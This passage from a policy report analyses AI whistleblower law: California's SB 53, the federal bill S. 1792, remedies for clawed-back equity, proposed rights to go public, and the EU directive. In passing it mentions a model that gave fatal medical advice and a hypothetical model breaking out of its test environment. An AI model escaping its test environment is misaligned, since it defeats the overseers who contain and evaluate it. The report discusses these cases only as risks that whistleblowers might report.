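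Protecting trade secrets is a poor reason to exclude most staff from whistleblower protection. SB 53 protects only reports to officials and people inside the company, and officials must strongly consider trade secrets before passing a report on. Even the wider definition would not have protected a contractor who gave secrets to a competitor. A better argument for the limit is that safety staff are best able to judge these risks, so protecting only them should produce fewer mistaken reports, but this assumes that the safety team sees every serious problem.

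Encode AI also endorsed the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would cover all employees and contractors, according to *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025). This suggests that supporters of California's bill accepted its narrow coverage more to get it passed than on principle.

### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

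The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, known as S. 1792, would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report any of the following:

- a violation of federal law connected with AI
- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security
- a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology.

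Whistleblowers could go to regulators, law enforcement or any member of Congress, or to a supervisor or colleague with authority to deal with the problem. The protections would cover Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to OpenAI's board about the company's security if directors count as people with that authority.

There is no minimum number of deaths, so the model that gave fatal medical advice might well qualify. Sayidali and colleagues add that courts have interpreted the words "substantial and specific" for decades without requiring a catastrophe. But speculative fears about the distant future would probably not be specific enough.

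Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the words about failing to respond appropriately. They argue that the whistleblower would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, and that the company could defend itself with any cosmetic fix. In Bullock and Arnold's example, the company did add safeguards, but its staff thought they were easy to bypass. The burden may be lighter than Gitau and colleagues suggest, because the bill protects anyone who "reasonably believes" that a violation has occurred, even if they are wrong. Still, the wording about failing to respond appropriately is new to federal whistleblower law, and employees could not know how courts would interpret it.

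Under the bill, no contract or company policy could waive these rights, and a company could not make a whistleblower go through arbitration before seeking help from the government or a court. Bullock and Arnold think this would clearly stop a company from using a non-disclosure agreement against a protected report.

Coons's office gave the chilling effect of severance and non-disclosure agreements as a reason for the bill, but the bill would not prohibit companies from writing them. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 Government Accountability Office report, which found that sweeping agreements deter reporting even when they are unenforceable, because employees do not know they are unenforceable. Gitau and colleagues propose copying the SEC's approach, which would make it illegal merely to keep a clause that people could reasonably understand to restrict protected reports. California's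 ban on entering into such contracts already does something similar for covered employees.

### The federal proposals in December 2026

S. 1792 had not become law by early December 2026. The page *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on Congress.wiki, an unofficial tracking site, records no progress after the bill's introduction on 15 May 2025. In June 2026 Senators Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which gave the idea its best chance of a vote, according to Sayidali and colleagues.

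The defence bill was not law yet either. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is dated 8 December, so even if the amendment has survived the negotiations, it does not protect anyone yet. Supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by the time the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

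A third proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), is a discussion draft from June that was still a draft in August. It has a section on whistleblowers, and Sayidali and colleagues think it shares some of the strengths of S. 1792 "to an extent".

The draft might also weaken the protection that Californians already have. Tech Policy Press's *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) describes a bill, apparently this one, that would override state laws on AI model development, including California's, for three years. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. California's general whistleblower law would presumably survive, since the draft preserves laws that apply to every industry. But SB 53's safety duties might no longer apply, in which case staff could not report breaches of them as legal violations.

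The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed in September 2026, is no substitute for a statute. Its commitments are voluntary, so an employee could not rely on them to get a job or equity back. The deadlines that Reuters reported in December concern internal safety teams, outside auditors and internal controls, none of which would change what staff may say under their contracts.

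### Whether taking equity counts as retaliation

Neither SB 53 nor S. 1792 mentions equity as a form of pay. Under SB 53, a loss in the value of equity is not property damage, so it does not count toward the $1 billion in damage that makes a risk catastrophic. A warning about something that would only wipe out a company's market value is therefore not a warning of catastrophic risk. The San Francisco Public Press misread the provision to mean that a whistleblower could not sue over a fall in the share price.

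Courts would therefore have to apply the general words about retaliation. Assuming the employee has made a protected report, the likely results are:

| What the company does | SB 53 | S. 1792 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancels vested equity | Probably retaliation against a current covered employee | Probably retaliation, even against someone who has left |
| Dismisses the person before equity vests | Retaliation, but compensation for the equity is uncertain | Retaliation, but double back pay may not include the equity |
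| Excludes a former employee from a tender offer | Doubtful, because the Act refers only to employees | Arguable, because the bill covers "post-employment" terms |

A company that cancels vested equity might argue that it has not prevented anyone from speaking. The Delaware Supreme Court accepted a similar argument about agreements under which people forfeit benefits if they compete. The argument should be harder to make under SB 53, which bans companies from retaliating against protected reports as well as from preventing them. Cancelling someone's equity under a contract because they made a protected report would clearly be retaliation.

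S. 1792 would entitle a dismissed whistleblower to reinstatement, double back pay and compensation for other losses. Gitau and colleagues think courts would probably award lost equity as part of these remedies, but the case law is unsettled, so they want the bill to specify that back pay includes "equity or equity-like compensation".

They argue that a remedy worth 20% to 30% of the real loss is inadequate. Their own pay figures suggest that doubling the cash alone would often do better than that. Suppose an Anthropic engineer on the median pay of $557,000 gets half of it in equity. After a year out of work, double back pay on the cash half would be:

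2 × $278,500 = $557,000.

That would replace the whole year's pay if the shares were worth what they were at the time of the grant. But the shares the engineer missed may have risen since:

| Rise in the share price since the grant | Pay lost in one year | Share of it that double cash pay replaces |
|---|---|---|
| None | $557,000 | 100% |
| To 3 times the price | $1,114,000 | 50% |
| To 9 times the price | $2,785,000 | 20% |

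Gitau and colleagues are therefore right about people whose shares have risen roughly six to nine times. Such a rise is plausible at a leading AI company, and these people have the most to lose by speaking out. A court might also find the loss less speculative now that Anthropic has a daily share price.

Delay can do as much harm as an inadequate award. Under S. 1792, a whistleblower would first complain to the Secretary of Labor and could normally go to court only if 180 days passed without a final decision. The plan in Gautam Shah's case gave dismissed staff three months to exercise their options, so a whistleblower with similar options could lose them before reaching court. Under SB 53, a covered employee could ask a judge for a temporary order straight away, which might stop the options from expiring. Gitau and colleagues want to add such orders to the federal bill.

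Both texts are weakest on tender offers. A company could argue that a share sale is between it and its shareholders and has nothing to do with employment. A former employee could answer that the federal bill prohibits discrimination "in any other manner" in post-employment terms. Even if that argument succeeded, the former employee would still own the shares, so a court would have to decide what the lost chance to sell them was worth.

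The proposed amendments would not clearly fix this. Gitau and colleagues would count equity as back pay, but someone shut out of a sale has not lost any pay. Sayidali and colleagues, all three of whom also worked on those amendments, suggest adding a sentence that expressly lists "equity clawbacks" as a form of retaliation. They recognise that company-controlled tender offers give employers leverage, but their wording may not cover exclusion from a tender offer, because the employee keeps the equity. The Right to Warn letter's wording is better because its ban on "hindering any vested economic benefit" would cover both clawbacks and exclusion.

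Gitau and colleagues also suggest fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue per violation for companies that retaliate. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, that would be up to $100 million, compared with $10,000 in California. A fine that large might deter a company that regarded one engineer's lost equity as a minor expense, though the fine would not go to the engineer.

### A right to go public

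Gitau and colleagues also want federal law to protect some disclosures to the press, the research community and the public. They work with AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, a think tank, and acknowledge that protection for going directly to the public would be new in the United States. An employee could go public in any of three situations:

1. The employee has reported the problem inside or outside the company, and nobody has taken adequate action within a reasonable time.
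2. The employee reasonably believes that there is an imminent and serious danger to public safety or health.
3. The employee reasonably believes that a report would be futile, or would lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence.

Classified information would not qualify. Gitau and colleagues argue that current law forces people either to use official channels that may not work or to lose all protection. They also present the proposal as an alternative to heavier regulation, because it would leave companies free to innovate and staff free to raise the alarm.

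Bullock and Arnold's concern about trade secrets is much stronger for public disclosures than for confidential reports, because the Attorney General can keep a document private but nobody can recall it once it is online. A public account of how a model breaks out of its test environment might also help someone reproduce the attack. The proposal could reduce this risk by protecting the disclosure of only those details people need to understand the danger.

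The third situation is also very broad. Many AI employees could reasonably fear retaliation, given how most of the named whistleblowers in the study by Dyck and colleagues fared, and they could then skip the official channels. Gitau and colleagues say they want those channels to remain the default, so they would need to narrow this situation, perhaps to cases where the regulator seems compromised.

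Their proposal for outside evaluators is less risky. S. 1792 covers people whom the company pays, which leaves out many researchers who test the company's models under an unpaid partnership. Gitau and colleagues would protect anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. A METR researcher would then have legal protection when reporting a company to a regulator. This change would not help an OpenAI employee who wanted to consult METR, but the right to go public might, since it would cover disclosures to the research community.

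AIWI runs a service called Third Opinion, which lets insiders put questions to independent experts anonymously and without revealing confidential information. This may be enough to find out whether a worry makes sense in general, but it won't help if the answer depends on a confidential test result.

### The European Union

The EU already protects some public disclosures. Its 2019 whistleblower directive covers breaches of many EU laws, and the AI Act extends it to breaches of that Act from 2 August 2026. People can normally go public if they have reported to an authority and it has not taken appropriate action in time, usually within three months. They can go public sooner if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. They can also skip the authority if reporting to it would risk retaliation or probably achieve little.

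The directive's rule on contracts closely resembles the one in S. 1792. No agreement, policy, condition of employment or pre-dispute arbitration clause can waive or limit a whistleblower's rights. People who reasonably believe that a disclosure is necessary to reveal a breach are also generally not liable for breaking a confidentiality clause.

The directive's definition of retaliation would fit disputes over equity fairly well. It covers any direct or indirect act or omission in a work-related context that is prompted by a report and causes unjustified harm. Leaving a former employee off the list for a tender offer is an omission, so they would have a good argument that it was retaliation, though each country's courts apply their own version of the rules. The directive also protects relatives who could suffer retaliation at work. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not, even though couples in the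 San Francisco area often both work in AI.

Like California's general whistleblower law, the directive covers breaches of law, not every danger. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring a grave danger may be a breach. Amendments to the Act in July 2026 postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review. Until those dates, staff who work on such systems will have fewer breaches to report.

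Many employees of the leading AI companies work in San Francisco or London, outside the EU. They can still send information to the European Commission, which has had an anonymous reporting tool for the AI Act since November 2025. But an EU country's whistleblower law would probably not stop an American company from firing an engineer in California or excluding them from its next share sale.
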